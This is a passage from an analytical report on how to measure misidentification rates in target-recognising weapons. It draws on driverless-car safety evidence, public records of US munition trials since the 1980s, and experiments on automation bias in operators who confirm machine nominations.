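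That was the best case, and measuring the rate to within 20 per cent would take about 96 deaths and 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years of driving by the same fleet. Google's cars had driven the furthest at the time, about 1.3 million miles. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not establish the cars' safety by test driving alone before selling them, and that safety would become harder to measure as the cars improved.

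Carmakers reportedly sometimes accept 50 per cent confidence for individual components. A weapons programme using that standard could show a misidentification rate below 1 in 1,000 with about 690 error-free trials, but software that misidentified exactly 1 in 1,000 targets would pass half the time.

*Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) criticises RAND and two companies for relying on the normal distribution, or bell curve, which is inaccurate when crashes are few. The criticism doesn't affect the 275 million figure, which comes from the exact formula. Kalra and Paddock also limit the bell curve to cases with more than 30 expected failures. But the criticism is a good warning for weapon testers, who will often have three errors or none. For three errors, the bell curve gives a 95 per cent range of −0.4 to 6.4, while the exact method gives 0.6 to 8.8. For no errors, the bell curve gives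 a margin of zero, which would imply that the software is perfect.

### Evidence other than miles

Nobody could wait 400 years, so developers turned to other kinds of evidence. In scenario testing, they stage a dangerous situation, such as a child running out from behind a parked van, as often as they like on a closed track or in simulation. Waymo, the driverless taxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, has compared its software's ability to avoid collisions with that of a model of a driver who is unimpaired and always watching the road. Like a stratified test, scenario testing gives a result for each situation, but it omits any that developers didn't think of. To turn the results into a crash rate, they also need to know how often each situation arises.

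Silent running, which engineers often call shadow mode, finds some of those situations. The software runs in a car that a person drives, and records what it would have done without controlling anything. Engineers then look at the moments when the driver and the software disagreed. If the software would have braked and the driver did not, the recording can't show what would have happened after braking. This matters less for target recognition, because classifying a truck as a launcher doesn't change what the truck does next. A captive flight tests a munition in the same way. Over a road with ten vehicles per square kilometre, covering 300 square kilometres would provide 3,000 vehicles, but establishing what each one was would take much longer than the flying.

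A safety case, or assurance case, combines different kinds of evidence in one argument. UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products first published in 2020, asks developers to write one and have independent assessors examine it. It sets no minimum mileage or pass mark. It also expects developers to attach measurable indicators to their claims and keep checking them after release, so that they can find out if a claim such as "the car stays stopped until the school bus pulls in its stop sign" is false in service. Waymo uses its safety case to judge whether its software is ready, and describes its crash statistics as validation after the fact.

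Developers also released their cars in stages. Kalra (2017), in *Challenges and Approaches to Realizing Autonomous Vehicle Safety and Mobility Benefits*, told Congress that there was still no proven, practical way to establish safety before widespread use. She recommended starting with small pilots in constrained settings, allowing larger fleets only after the smaller ones had done well, and regularly sharing mileage and crash data. Waymo opened to the public in Phoenix in 2020, San Francisco in 2022 and Los Angeles in 2023.

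### Crash reports and the latest comparisons

Since 2021 the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has required companies to report crashes involving automated driving systems. The reports arrive quickly. When a Waymo car struck a child near a school on 23 January 2026, the company told the agency the same day and filed the formal report five days later, according to NHTSA (2026).

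By June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, and at their recent pace they would have passed 275 million about a week later. The table compares their crashes on ordinary streets with the number expected from human drivers over the same distance in the same areas. The counts follow from the company's published differences and percentages:

| Type of crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
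|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | −95% |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | −82% |
| Any injury | 1,024 | 183 | −82% |

Detecting a large difference takes much less data than detecting a small one. Even three serious crashes are enough for a firm conclusion here, because the upper end of the exact range is about nine, far below 58.

The comparison has some weaknesses. Police never hear about many human crashes, so Waymo raises the human injury rate using a national estimate that may not fit its cities. Waymo also says that it can't match the time of day, even though crashes are more frequent late at night. It adds that its cities have no significant snow. The company has also kept changing the software, so the miles were not all driven by the same product.

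An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, supports the general result. *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) covers about 50 million driverless miles up to 2024 and counts only crashes that a person would normally report to the police. Waymo's cars had 68 per cent fewer of these crashes than human drivers, and 81 per cent fewer crashes with injuries. The figure for all reportable crashes ranged from 76 per cent fewer in Phoenix to 4 per cent more in Austin, where the sample was small.

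The researchers had to discard hundreds of duplicate records and then about a quarter of the reported crashes, for reasons such as the automation being switched off. They could calculate a crash rate only for Waymo, because the regulator requires companies to report crashes but not mileage, and only Waymo publishes its driverless miles.

### The school-bus fault

On 20 August 2025 Waymo released software that changed how its cars predicted what other road users would do. The cars already had a feature to keep them from obstructing buses. With the new predictions, this feature could treat a car that had stopped for a school bus as blocking it, and the car could drive on while the bus's red lights were still flashing. The feature had not caused this problem before that release, according to Waymo's filing with NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025).

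Field monitoring recorded the first known case on 22 September. In October engineers noticed that cars were passing school buses more often and found the cause. Waymo installed a correction between 5 and 17 November and in December formally recalled the software in 3,067 vehicles. It knew of 12 police citations and no collisions.

Neither crash statistics nor mileage could have revealed this fault. Nobody was hit, so there were no crashes to count. NHTSA's investigation file, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), puts Waymo's driving at about two million miles a week, so the 12 citations came from something like 17 million miles. That is a low rate per mile, but the relevant count is the number of stopped school buses the cars encountered, which the recall report doesn't give.

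Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that Waymo believed the correction made its cars better than human drivers around school buses. The violations continued, and by late January the Austin school district had documented 23, recorded by cameras on the buses (Education Week, 2026). NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes one in which the car stopped correctly and queried a remote assistant about whether the bus had its signals on. The assistant wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past, even though the new software may have been working as designed.

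In November 2026 the regulator opened an inquiry into whether the correction was adequate, because most of the incidents had happened after it, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). To show that its cars now pass fewer than 1 in 1,000 stopped buses, Waymo would need about 3,000 encounters without a violation, counting only those with the corrected software.

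Other faults have appeared only in service, and they show that a fleet with a very good average can still handle a particular scene badly. In May 2026 Waymo recalled cars that might not stop for flooded lanes on faster roads, and in June it recalled cars that could enter closed freeway construction zones. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports two more recalls in November, one concerning closed freeway lanes and the other for cars that failed to stay stopped for police hand signals.

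### What weapons programmes can borrow

Staged release suits weapons well. A munition could first be carried over ordinary traffic without being released, then attack targets on a range, then operate over open sea or empty desert, with each stage limited to what the previous stage's results supported. Kalra argued that some early risk on the roads might be acceptable because human drivers kill people in the meantime and the cars improve with experience. Unlike road users, however, civilians under a munition's flight path may get no benefit from its improvement.

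Safety cases can be adapted from automated driving to weapons with little change, and the Department of Defense's guidebook already recommends them, along with continued testing after a weapon has been accepted. Incident reports would work for weapons too, if they included the area searched and the objects that the software correctly left alone, because a record of wrong attacks is of limited use without them. The driving reports lack the equivalent information.

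Automated driving offers the best reason for optimism. Proving its safety statistically looked hopeless in 2016, but ten years later Waymo has strong evidence on injuries. Weapon testers have an easier task in one respect, because they need an error rate per object, and an aircraft can pass thousands of civilian vehicles in a few peacetime flights without endangering anyone. An armed force also owns its munitions and could log every target declaration they make, as Waymo does with its cars.

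But Waymo gathered its evidence by operating in the same cities, in the same kinds of traffic, every day for years. A munition may stay in storage until its only flight, over a country where its makers never tested it. Other road users also make driving safer, because drivers try to avoid collisions and school buses have flashing lights. Mistakes on the road are visible to cameras, police, passengers and insurers, and the regulator opened its school-bus investigation because of media reports. If a munition destroys a milk tanker behind enemy lines, the force that fired it may record a launcher destroyed. There is also no good human benchmark, because there is no equivalent of police crash data for how often soldiers misidentify trucks.

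A more serious difference is that an enemy can change what the weapon encounters, while the rule of three assumes that future encounters will come from the same population as the trials. Suppose the software misidentifies half of all tarpaulin-covered hay wagons, and such wagons make up 1 in 10,000 vehicles. They add only 0.005 percentage points to the false report probability, and a test on 3,000 ordinary vehicles would probably not include one. If the enemy discovers the weakness and parks covered wagons along the roads until they make up 1 in 20 vehicles, they add 2.5 percentage points, with no change in the software. More error-free trials on ordinary traffic would tighten the bound for ordinary traffic but would not reduce those 2.5 points.

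A programme can therefore use the methods of automated driving to support a limit on how often a weapon misidentifies targets. The limit applies to one version of the software, in a surveyed region, with civilian traffic that nobody has rearranged. It is useful because much of the danger to civilians comes from weapons mistaking ordinary vehicles for targets. It lapses when the software changes, and an enemy can make it irrelevant within hours by rearranging the traffic.

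## What trials of target-recognising weapons have found since the 1980s

In the 1980s the United States was developing several munitions that would find armoured vehicles by themselves, mainly for a war against the Soviet Union and its allies. Such a munition usually destroys itself in its first full trial, so each programme had only dozens or hundreds of firings to learn from. Public reports on four of these programmes describe how well the weapons performed and which parts failed, but contain very little about attacks on the wrong objects.

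### SADARM

SADARM, short for Sense and Destroy Armor, was an Army artillery shell that carried two submunitions, small weapons that separated from the shell above the target area. Each submunition slowed itself with a parachute and spun as it fell, scanning the ground with an infrared sensor and a millimetre wave sensor, which works like a short-range radar. If it detected an armoured vehicle, it fired a metal penetrator at the vehicle. Otherwise it was supposed to destroy itself.

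In reliability tests that began in 1992, only 7 of the 46 submunitions the Army fired worked properly, according to *Sense and Destroy Armor* (1993), a report by GAO, Congress's audit agency. The Army traced the failures to 39 causes, such as torn parachutes and broken antenna cables, and after more firings it concluded that it had fixed them all.

In June 1993 it began a test of 72 submunitions, from which it wanted 24 hits. It stopped after 42 submunitions and 9 hits, and abandoned the test on 2 July. An Army team then looked for the causes:

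| Result | Submunitions | Causes suggested by the Army team |
|---|---|---|
| Hit | 9 | |
| Near miss, within 3 metres | 8 | Unstable descent in perhaps half, sensor failure in one |
| Wide miss, by more than 6 metres | 6 | Unstable descent in up to six, sensor failure in two |
| Self-destructed on the ground | 12 | Sensor failure in seven |
| Dud | 7 | Probably electrical faults |

The causes overlap, and the team also blamed collisions in flight for six failures. An Army official linked the sensor failures to faulty distance measurements, which collision damage or an unstable descent might have caused. None of the listed causes was misidentifying an object.

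However, the scoring had no category for firing at the wrong object. If a submunition had fired at a warm rock ten metres from a howitzer, the testers could have recorded the shot as a wide miss. The team said it could not find the root causes of many failures because the testers had gathered too little data, so it could hardly have ruled out such mistakes.

The Army had also arranged the test so that every submunition should have had two or three targets in view. A submunition that self-destructed had therefore failed, though self-destructing would have been correct over a road with only civilian traffic. Because every submunition was supposed to fire, the test couldn't produce a false report probability.

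Later versions of SADARM did better. In 1994, 11 of 26 submunitions hit targets at a range of about 15 kilometres, and the Pentagon allowed limited production in March 1995. In 1996, 8 of 18 hit targets at 18 kilometres, according to *Sense and Destroy Armor (SADARM)*, a report by the Pentagon's operational test office.

The 1997 trials were the most varied. The Army fired at real vehicles and stand-ins in Arizona and Alaska, in sun, rain and snow, and hid targets with foliage, nets and earth banks. Other armoured vehicles stood around the main group. DOT&E concluded that a submunition that worked properly and arrived over the target could destroy vehicles in these conditions. But the Army had aimed the guns using wind measurements from the target area, which a gun crew would not have in combat.

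In August 1998 soldiers fired 120 SADARM shells at real vehicles 19.4 kilometres away, using wind measurements taken near the guns. The shells destroyed fewer vehicles than required, and DOT&E judged SADARM "not effective".

DOT&E was considering three explanations for the drop: unreliable submunitions at long range, the enemy countermeasures in the test, and wind. The targets were laid out almost exactly as in one of the successful 1997 trials, so the countermeasures alone probably don't explain the drop. The range and the aiming method had both changed, so the trial could not separate their effects. In a separate test at 18 kilometres, only 11 of 25 submunitions had worked properly. If the 240 in the August trial were about as reliable, only around 105 would have tested the sensor's ability to recognise targets.

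The Army still used SADARM in Iraq in 2003, where the Third Infantry Division fired 108 of the shells and recorded 48 destroyed vehicles. In its after-action report, the division called the weapon "more lethal than originally thought". Its gunners usually fired a few shells at stationary vehicles that someone had already located, so the submunitions had only a small area to search. As many as 168 of the 216 submunitions did not destroy a vehicle. Some may have been duds or misses and others may have hit the wrong thing, but the report does not account for them.

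### The Sensor Fuzed Weapon

The Air Force's Sensor Fuzed Weapon is a cluster bomb that scatters 40 projectiles over an area. Each has an infrared sensor and fires a penetrator when it detects heat from a vehicle, such as the heat of a warm engine.

Its published results are much better. By May 1991 the Air Force had completed 35 developmental tests, two of which failed, and 14 operational tests, three of which failed, according to GAO's *Munitions Procurement* (1991). In two of the failed operational tests, a dispenser did not open. In the third, the dispenser's fins did not open and it drifted off target. In an early analysis, the test manager attributed all three failures to the aircraft's release equipment.

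In 27 tests with live warheads, the weapon disabled on average about 60 per cent more vehicles per aircraft pass than required. The Air Force had also run ten tests with countermeasures meant to confuse the sensor and altimeter, but had analysed only three, in which the weapon beat the requirement.

Testers scored the Sensor Fuzed Weapon by how many vehicles it disabled in a formation of tanks, personnel carriers, artillery and trucks. The Department of Defense Inspector General's *Acquisition of the Sensor Fuzed Weapon* (1995) lists trucks and other support vehicles as secondary targets, so hitting a truck counted as a success. That is reasonable for a truck in an armoured column, but a civilian truck also has a warm engine, and neither GAO nor the Inspector General describes a test of whether the sensor would ignore one.

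An audit in 1990 had found the planned operational tests inadequate. The Inspector General asked the Air Force to include representative Soviet vehicles, realistic infrared signatures and realistic terrain, and later considered its response adequate. These changes would have made the targets more realistic, but they didn't require the Air Force to add anything the weapon shouldn't attack.

The tests also concentrated on low-altitude releases. The weapon had to work when released from anywhere between 200 and 20,000 feet, yet the Air Force ran or planned 93 per cent of its 45 operational test releases at 3,000 feet or below. It intended to estimate performance at other heights with a computer model. In 1996 DOT&E found the weapon effective only in low, level or shallow-dive attacks, according to its *Sensor Fuzed Weapon (SFW)*. The Air Force approved full production a month later and developed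 a tail kit to correct for wind.

Wind drift is a delivery failure, but it can lead to a misidentification. A dispenser that drifts a few hundred metres releases its projectiles over ground the pilot did not choose, and the sensors then search whatever is there. If the test range is empty outside the target area, the testers record a miss, but in a populated area the same drift might put the projectiles above a car park, where the sensors could mistake cars for targets. A full test would therefore have to include civilian objects around the target area as well as inside it.

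The improved version had a more sensitive sensor, meant to detect cooler vehicles and expand the range of targets. The manufacturer told Flight International that in its first test the new version scored four times as many hits as the old one and covered nearly twice the area. Covering twice the area means passing over about twice as many false targets, and a sensor that detects cooler tanks may well detect more cars. The published results don't show whether either change caused more false attacks. A later Pentagon report, also called *Sensor Fuzed Weapon (SFW)*, rated the improved weapon satisfactory. When the Air Force changed a parachute delay in 2004, it tested the change against the same arrangement of targets as before. This was a sensible way to check for new delivery faults, but it added no new kinds of object to the test.

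### Sensors in the 1991 Gulf War

The Gulf War gave the Air Force a reason to care about releasing weapons from higher altitudes. Crews had trained mainly for low attacks before the war, but early in the air campaign commanders moved them to medium and high altitudes to protect them from ground fire.

In GAO's *Operation Desert Storm* (1996), pilots said that cloud, rain, fog, smoke and even high humidity seriously degraded their infrared, video and laser systems. They also said they could not tell whether a presumed target was a tank or a truck, or whether it had already been destroyed. According to the Inspector General, bad weather made about a third of attack sorties ineffective.

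The study covered people looking at displays, so it doesn't measure any software's error rate. But a weapon using similar sensors from similar distances would face much the same problem, because software can't recover a shape that the sensor never recorded. GAO concluded that many advanced systems needed specific conditions to work well, and that these were not consistently present during the war. Iraq's terrain and climate were generally favourable to air attack, so conditions elsewhere could be worse.

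GAO could not calculate how often pilots attacked the wrong vehicle. It matched records of strikes with damage assessments only for fixed strategic targets. Those assessments were incomplete and could not separate one weapon's effects from another's. GAO also had pilots' accounts of confusing trucks with tanks, but the pilots were not a random sample, and nobody had recorded how many trucks they had flown over. Even so, the accounts are good evidence that trials should include trucks and wrecks seen through haze.

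GAO also found that many claims by the Pentagon and manufacturers about weapons in the war were overstated, misleading, inconsistent with the best data or impossible to verify. The worst examples were claims about the F-117 stealth aircraft, the Tomahawk cruise missile and laser-guided bombs. None of these weapons chose its own targets, but the findings are a reason to be cautious about relying on a manufacturer's summary of a trial.

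### BAT

The Brilliant Anti-Armor submunition, or BAT, was an Army weapon that glided towards the sound of moving armoured vehicles and then used an infrared sensor to pick one out. A single missile carried 13.

In 1995 the Army and the Office of the Secretary of Defense relaxed the standards for starting limited production of BAT. Under the new rules, the Army did not have to show that the missile could release the submunitions successfully, according to GAO's *Brilliant Antiarmor Submunition* (1997). It planned to drop them from a subsonic test aircraft, although the missile would release them at supersonic speed. After GAO objected, Congress's defence committees removed $85.2 million for BAT from the 1998 budget and the Army delayed the production decision by a year, GAO later recorded. The dispute was about release from the missile, and GAO's summary mentions no standard for false attacks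 before or after the change.

The Army began limited production in 1999 and fired three missiles at groups of vehicles in fiscal 2001. Two were part of the operational test and one was a technical test. DOT&E's *Annual Report FY2001* (2002) describes the results:

| Mission | Targets and conditions | Result |
|---|---|---|
| First | Moving vehicles with countermeasures, deliberate aiming error, wind | No hits |
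| Second | The same countermeasures, small aiming error | Two armoured personnel carriers and a truck hit |
| Third | Three columns without countermeasures, only the middle one moving, turbulent air | Four vehicles hit in an outer column, one of them twice |

Wind noise made it hard for the acoustic sensors on the Army's BAT anti-armour submunition to detect targets. In the third mission, BAT hit stationary vehicles with their engines running fast, although this version was meant for moving ones. The Pentagon's operational test office (DOT&E) thought that background noise and errors in measuring altitude, probably caused by turbulence, explained most of the problems. The submunitions also had hardware and software faults, and only 31 of 37 worked as designed. The Army cancelled the rest of the operational test after two of its five planned missions.

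The hit on the truck is the clearest misidentification in the public record of these trials. BAT was meant to attack combat vehicles, and DOT&E noted only that the truck hit "does not count in scoring". The testers counted it as neither a success nor an error.

DOT&E did not publish enough data to turn that hit into an error rate. The three missiles carried 39 submunitions, which hit vehicles eight times. Seven of those hits were on armoured vehicles, which suggests a precision of 88 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from about 47 to almost 100 per cent. That figure leaves out any submunition that dived on ground it had misidentified as a tank. DOT&E also didn't say how many trucks the submunitions encountered, so outsiders can't calculate the false report probability.

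A planned improved BAT would also have attacked missile launchers and rocket launchers, which can resemble trucks more closely than tanks do. Its developers flew the sensor over Michigan to collect target signatures, and built a recoverable version that locked onto a target, tracked it briefly and then opened a parachute. This version could have helped measure misidentification, because testers could have dropped the same unit near civilian trucks repeatedly. DOT&E reported faults in its sensors and recovery system, but no trials near civilian trucks.

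### LOCAAS

The Low-Cost Autonomous Attack System (LOCAAS) was the most similar of these weapons to the launcher-hunting munition. It was a small missile that searched an area with a laser scanner and chose its own target.

An early, unpowered version of the weapon made its last flight in about 1998, when a Cessna released it 1.8 kilometres from an array of tank targets and a Scud missile launcher. The journalist Graham Warwick reported that it selected the launcher. It carried no warhead, but the manufacturer said it would have scored a direct hit.

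The trial tested whether the weapon could tell one vehicle from another, but the other vehicles Warwick mentions were all tank targets, so even a wrong choice would have been an attack on a valid type of target. Placing a fuel truck beside the launcher would have tested misidentification.

A later powered version flew more than 40 nautical miles in 15 minutes, searched a planned area and reported the targets it identified, with an operator in the loop. By late 2005 Lockheed Martin counted five successful flights, one with a live warhead, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. The magazine did not report how many flights had failed, what objects the missile passed or whether it misidentified any of them. Even if all five flights were completed without a false attack, the true rate could have been as high as 45 per cent of missions, at 95 per cent confidence. The Air Force never fielded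 LOCAAS.

### What was on the ranges

The public accounts are uneven, but they give a fair idea of what the testers put in front of each weapon:

| Trial | Objects described | Weather and concealment | What testers scored |
|---|---|---|---|
| SADARM, 1997 and 1998 | Armoured vehicles, some stand-ins in 1997 | Rain, snow and wind; nets, banks and foliage | Hits and kills |
| Sensor Fuzed Weapon, to 1991 | Armoured vehicles and military trucks | Several countermeasures | Kills per pass |
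| BAT, 2001 | Armoured vehicles and at least one truck | Wind; countermeasures in two missions | Hits, except on the truck |
| LOCAAS, about 1998 | Scud launcher and tank targets | None described | Choice of target |

GAO, DOT&E and the press reports mention no civilian vehicles, wrecks or decoys that the weapon was supposed to ignore. SADARM's testers dealt with bad weather best. The Army also tested whether JSTARS, the radar aircraft that was to find BAT's targets, could locate armoured columns. The three-day test took place on flat ground with little clutter and "no extraneous targets", and the aircraft was unavailable for half of that time.

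Testers could count wrong engagements when that was the purpose of the trial. In September 2001 the Army tested a device that let tank crews send an electronic query to a vehicle before firing at it. At Fort Hood in Texas, crews engaged about 4,000 silhouettes, and DOT&E reported that units with the device engaged significantly fewer friendly silhouettes than units without it. DOT&E would not apply the result to combat, because only one equipped vehicle was on the range at a time and the crews did not find the exercise very stressful. The trial tested crews and a radio device rather than recognition software, but a weapon trial could use the same layout, with civilian vehicles in place of the friendly silhouettes.

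Cost may explain some of the omissions. The first phase of the Sensor Fuzed Weapon's operational tests used 35 weapons and cost $35 million. At $1 million a weapon, a programme has a strong reason to fill the range with targets, because a projectile that correctly does not attack a bus adds nothing to the kill count. Programmes also had to pay part of the test ranges' overheads, which DOT&E said encouraged managers to test as little as possible.

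### Whether the tests caught the faults in time

Testing arguably worked, because it exposed faults that soldiers would otherwise have discovered in combat. The Army stopped SADARM's trials in 1993 instead of starting production, DOT&E found the Sensor Fuzed Weapon's limits at altitude, and poor results ended BAT's operational test.

Some of the tests came late. The Pentagon allowed limited production of SADARM three years before the operational test in which it failed, and BAT also entered production before its operational test. The faults that testers found were mostly in parachutes, fuzes, dispensers and electronics, or were caused by wind. These faults can occur whatever is on the ground, so a trial can reveal them with only targets on the range, but it can't reveal misidentification unless the range also contains objects that the weapon could mistake for targets.

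Alternatively, trials on target-rich ranges may never have measured misidentification. The public evidence mostly supports this view, though the choice of targets made some sense at the time. The Sensor Fuzed Weapon was meant for use against massed Soviet-style armour, where most vehicles would have been valid targets. By 1991 the Warsaw Pact had collapsed, and the Defense Intelligence Agency expected smaller conflicts in Europe and elsewhere. The expected mix of military and civilian vehicles may have changed a great deal, but the published scores were still based on kills.

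Secrecy limits both readings. The Sensor Fuzed Weapon's kill figures are classified, so the public knows that the weapon beat its requirement by 60 per cent but not what the requirement was. DOT&E's 2001 report has a classified annex, and GAO's Gulf War study is a summary of a classified one. Testers may have counted false attacks, especially on sensor flights without live weapons, and kept the results secret, so it is safer to say that they published no misidentification rates than that they measured none.

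The Sensor Fuzed Weapon's performance requirements are an indirect sign that such measurements were not a priority. The Inspector General's public version leaves the kill figures blank but keeps the headings, and none of them covers attacks on the wrong objects. The headings cover matters such as weight, shelf life, release height, reliability, and kills per pass with and without countermeasures.

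## Measuring errors when an operator confirms the machine's choice

When a person has to approve each of the software's nominations, testing the software and the operators separately and multiplying their error rates gives too low a figure if both tend to make the same mistakes. If the software misidentifies 10 per cent of trucks as launchers, and so does an operator looking at the same pictures, multiplying gives 1 per cent, or 10 trucks in every 1,000.

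Multiplying the software's error rate by the operator's gives the combined error rate only if the two make their mistakes independently, which is unlikely when both are judging the same image. Suppose 400 of 1,000 trucks are under tarpaulins, and the software and the operator each misidentify 100 of those and none of the others. The software nominates 100 trucks as targets, all of them covered. The operator misidentifies a quarter of covered trucks, so the operator will wrongly confirm about 25 of the 100, instead of the 10 expected from a 10 percent overall error rate.

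The machine's and the operator's mistakes can also overlap less than this. Software that has learned to recognise gravel instead of launchers will nominate trucks parked on gravel that no person would confuse with a launcher, and the operator may reject nearly all of them.

The nomination can also change the operator's judgement. A person who sees a box marked "launcher" around a blurred shape may more readily see a launcher there. Operators may rely on an automated system more than its reliability justifies, which is called automation bias, or reject advice they should follow, which is called algorithm aversion. If operators approve 40 of the 100 trucks after seeing the label, but would have called only 25 of them launchers without it, the label caused 15 of the 40 mistakes.

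### How many approvals are wrong

Suppose the software makes 100 nominations, of which 10 are false, and operators wrongly reject 5 per cent of the true ones. The share of approvals that are wrong then depends on how many false nominations the operators catch:

| | No review | Careful review | Hurried review |
|---|---|---|---|
| False nominations caught | 0% | 60% | 20% |
| False nominations approved | 10 | 4 | 8 |
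| True nominations approved | 90 | 85.5 | 85.5 |
| Share of approvals that are wrong | 10% | 4.5% | 8.6% |

The hurried operators reject 6.5 nominations on average, and 4.5 of those are real targets. Their review makes the approvals only slightly more accurate than the software's list.

If f is the share of nominations that are false, c the share of false ones that operators catch, and r the share of true ones that they wrongly reject, then:

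share of approvals that are wrong = f(1 − c) / (f(1 − c) + (1 − f)(1 − r))

The value of f depends on the base rate, so it changes from place to place. If half the nominations were false, the same careful operators would be wrong in 30 per cent of their approvals and the hurried ones in 46 per cent.

Percentages can understate the effect of working faster. A team that reviews 50 nominations a day carefully will approve about 2 false ones. If it reviews 500 a day in a hurry, it will approve about 40. That is twenty times as many wrong approvals, even though the share of approvals that are wrong has only roughly doubled.

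### Experiments on automation bias

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to sort pictures of aircraft into friendly and enemy by the shape of their wings and tails. After five practice rounds, each person did ten more, with a limit of 7 or 10 seconds per round. In most rounds they gave an answer, saw advice attributed to an AI program or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. The advice was right or wrong at random.

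People changed their answers in 23 per cent of the rounds with advice. When the advice came from AI, the estimated rate was 20 per cent for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25 per cent for those in the middle and 16 per cent for those with the most. Describing the AI as extensively tested rather than still in testing raised the rate by about 2 percentage points.

These effects are modest. A changed answer isn't necessarily a mistake, because about half the advice was right. Participants averaged only 2.65 correct answers out of 5 in practice, barely better than guessing, so many of them had good reason to take advice from any source.

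Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment*, repeated the experiment in May 2025 with cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. They compared the cadets with people from the earlier survey who were no older than 25 and had attended university. The last row covers the easier rounds, in which a careful person could have checked the answer, and adjusts for differences such as age, sex and practice scores:

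| | Cadets | Comparable public |
|---|---|---|
| People | 236 | 702 |
| Correct answers in practice | 77% | 52% |
| Switched to the AI's answer when it was wrong (95% range) | 8.3% (4.4 to 12.1%) | 18.2% (15.0 to 21.3%) |

The cadets were less than half as likely as the public to switch to a wrong answer. But a weapon tester can't treat 8.3 per cent as the rate of wrong approvals, because it leaves out people whose first answer already matched the machine's wrong advice. If first answers were about as accurate as in the practice rounds, cadets agreed with wrong advice about 31 per cent of the time and the public about 66 per cent. These estimates are rough and probably too low, since the practice rounds had no time limit.

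The study also reports that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 per cent of trials. That figure probably includes people who had already given the right answer, because the number of trials scored is close to the total number of easier rounds with AI advice. The figure is therefore weak evidence of how often operators would reject real targets.

The study also cannot show that West Point's training caused the difference between the cadets and the public. Fewer than half of the invited cadets took part, and the public had answered three years earlier, when fewer people had used AI. Horowitz told Defense One (2026) that the cadets' training was "probably not representative of the average military right now".

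Participants in both experiments gave an answer before seeing the advice, whereas an operator confirming a nomination sees the machine's answer first, so the machine's influence could well be stronger than these results suggest. Hiding the label until the operator has identified the object might reduce this influence. Kahn and colleagues cite research in which the most effective designs encouraged people to check a system's output independently. Independent checking takes time, so testers would need to measure whether operators still did it under pressure.

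### What observers expect to see

An operator's expectations can affect errors more than the image does. In *A Model of False Alarms in Target Acquisition by Human Observers* (Silk, 1995), the Institute for Defense Analyses examined Army tests in which people searched infrared-style images for military vehicles without help from software. In one test, most images that contained any targets had three to seven. In another, about 85 per cent of images had exactly one. Observers in the first test made about 20 times as many false alarms as those in the second.

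The images differed too, since the first test used photographs of a model landscape and the second used real infrared pictures. Part of the second test provided a cleaner comparison, because the Army showed observers the same ten backgrounds repeatedly and altered only the target to make it look less like a military vehicle. When observers missed the disguised target, they made more false alarms in the unchanged background. They had learned to expect one target per image, and apparently kept looking until they found something to report. Silk concluded that the observers' state of mind affected false alarms much more than clutter did.

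Silk also found that observers differed more in their willingness to declare a target than in their ability to recognise one. Some people's "100 per cent confidence" declarations were about as reliable as other people's "0 per cent" ones. A test with two or three operators could therefore give a very misleading catch rate, and an operator's stated confidence means little until testers compare it with that person's results.

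The same thing could easily happen to operators reviewing a machine's nominations, although nobody in these tests was doing that. An operator who has just seen 50 correct nominations will probably expect the next one to be correct too. Kahn and colleagues cite a review that found people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varied.

Better software may therefore bring less benefit than a test of the software alone suggests. Suppose developers cut false nominations from 10 to 5 in every 100, but operators become so trusting that they catch only 20 per cent of them instead of 60. The share of approvals that are wrong falls only from 4.5 to 4.2 per cent, because the operators' lower vigilance cancels almost all of the improvement.

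### Designing the test

Testers should use the same scenes for the person alone, the machine alone and the two together. They should divide the scenes among the operators so that nobody sees one twice. With the 100 covered trucks that the software nominated, the results might look like this:

| What operators see | Trucks they call launchers |
|---|---|
| The image alone, without time pressure | 25 of 100 |
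| The image and the nomination, without time pressure | 40 of 100 |
| The image and the nomination, with a real time limit | 80 of 100 |

The first two rows show the effect of the nomination, and the last two show the effect of haste. Testers also need results for real launchers, because an operator who rejected everything would catch every false nomination. The main scores are the share of false nominations approved, the share of true ones rejected and the time per decision. If operators can ask for another look, testers should count those requests separately, since there may be no time for one in combat.

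The "together" condition needs false nominations planted among the true ones, in about the proportion expected in use. Equal numbers suit a test of the software alone but won't work here, because people notice when half the nominations are wrong and become more suspicious. The experiments with aircraft pictures also have this weakness.

If false nominations are as rare in the test as in real use, operators must review many nominations. To measure a catch rate of 60 per cent to within 10 percentage points, testers need about 92 false nominations. If 1 nomination in 10 is false, operators must review about 920. If only 1 in 100 is false, they must review 9,200, which would take about 300 hours at two minutes each. These figures assume that decisions are independent, so testers should spread the work over many operators and allow for differences between them.

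Silk recommended a new kind of test in which observers get "controlled, repeatable preconditioning". For a nomination system, each session could start with a long unscored run, so that operators develop the expectations they would have on an ordinary shift. Some of the planted errors should come in the last hour to measure the effect of fatigue. The cadets' survey was too short to do this, taking a median of 12 minutes.

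The test should also give operators a realistic workload. Kahn and colleagues report that before 2026, an American corps using the Maven Smart System needed only 20 people to match the performance of a targeting cell that had used more than 2,000 in the 2003 Iraq war. If 20 people will do the job in combat, the test should give 20 people as many nominations as they would handle there, along with the radio calls, interruptions and other duties.

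Operators should also use the final display and receive the briefing they would get in service. The cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as well tested, so telling operators that the software is "95 per cent accurate" could affect the result. The Department of Defense directive on autonomous weapons requires displays that trained operators can readily understand and that give clear feedback on the system's status, but operators could still approve most of the false nominations on a display that meets those requirements.

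### The Patriot shootdowns

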